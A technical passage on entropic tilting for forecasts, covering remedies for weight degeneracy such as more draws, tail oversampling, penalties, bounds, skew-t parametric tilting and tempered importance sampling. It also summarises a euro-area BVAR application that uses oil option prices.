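The simplest remedy is to simulate more draws. Under the Gaussian rule, 1,000 effective draws require about 2,700 draws for a shift of one standard deviation, 55,000 for two and 8.1 million for three. The first two are manageable for most models. Krueger and colleagues ran their estimation algorithm for 40,000 draws and kept every eighth one, because successive draws of the coefficients resemble each other. A forecaster could get more draws with little extra computation by simulating several futures from each set of coefficients, though this adds no new coefficient values.

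Oversampling the tails uses computing time more efficiently. The forecaster simulates from a distribution with more draws near the target and gives each draw a baseline weight pᵢ proportional to the model's density at that draw divided by the sampling density. The tilting formula then works as before. This takes extra programming, and draws chosen for one target may work poorly for another.

When the numerical search failed, Krueger and colleagues added a small penalty on the tilting parameters, which makes the constraint hold only approximately. In the five-draw example, adding 0.01γ² to M gives a mean of about 2.495 when the target is 2.5, a harmless error. But the same penalty also produces an answer for the impossible target of 4.5, with a mean of 3.88 and 89 percent of the weight on one draw. The forecaster has to compare the weighted mean with the target to notice the problem.

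Forecasters can reduce the distance between the baseline and the target by setting bounds instead of an exact value. If a nowcast is three standard deviations from the baseline and the forecaster accepts any mean within half a standard deviation of the nowcast, the effective share rises sixteenfold, to 0.19 percent. The tilted mean is then at the edge of the accepted range nearest the baseline, so the forecaster gives up part of the outside information.

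Montes-Galdón and colleagues change the method itself by fitting a skew-t distribution, a smooth curve with adjustable skewness and tail fatness, to a histogram of the model's draws, subject to the constraints. This parametric tilting measures relative entropy with the baseline as the first argument, the reverse of ordinary tilting. When they imposed the survey's mean on the 2020 forecast, the result had a single peak and a long lower tail, though it depends on the assumed shape. The last step reweights the original draws to match the fitted curve, so if hardly any of them contain a deep contraction, the forecasts for other variables still rest on very few draws. The examples cover one variable at a time, and the paper does not test the method's accuracy over many dates.

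Another option is to approach the target gradually. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) treats this as the alternative to more draws, since smaller steps reduce the divergence between successive distributions. The draws must be refreshed between steps, because reweighting the same draws twice by exp(1.5y) is equivalent to reweighting them once by exp(3y). Tempered importance sampling does this by reweighting the draws slightly, resampling them, and then moving each one at random in a way that preserves the current distribution. A shift of half a standard deviation keeps 78 percent of the draws effective, and six such steps cover three standard deviations. The moves require calculating the model's density at new points, which is more demanding than simulating from the model.

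In *Conditional density forecasting*, Montes-Galdón, Paredes and Wolf describe their 2022 version of this algorithm, which requires a complete target distribution instead of just a mean or variance. They fitted skew-t distributions to oil option prices and imposed them on a euro-area BVAR. With prices from March 4, 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, the median inflation forecast for the first two periods rose almost to the model's original 84th percentile. In a real-time test with data from late 2013 to the third quarter of 2021, the oil information made inflation forecasts much more accurate in the first half of 2020 but did not help in calmer periods.
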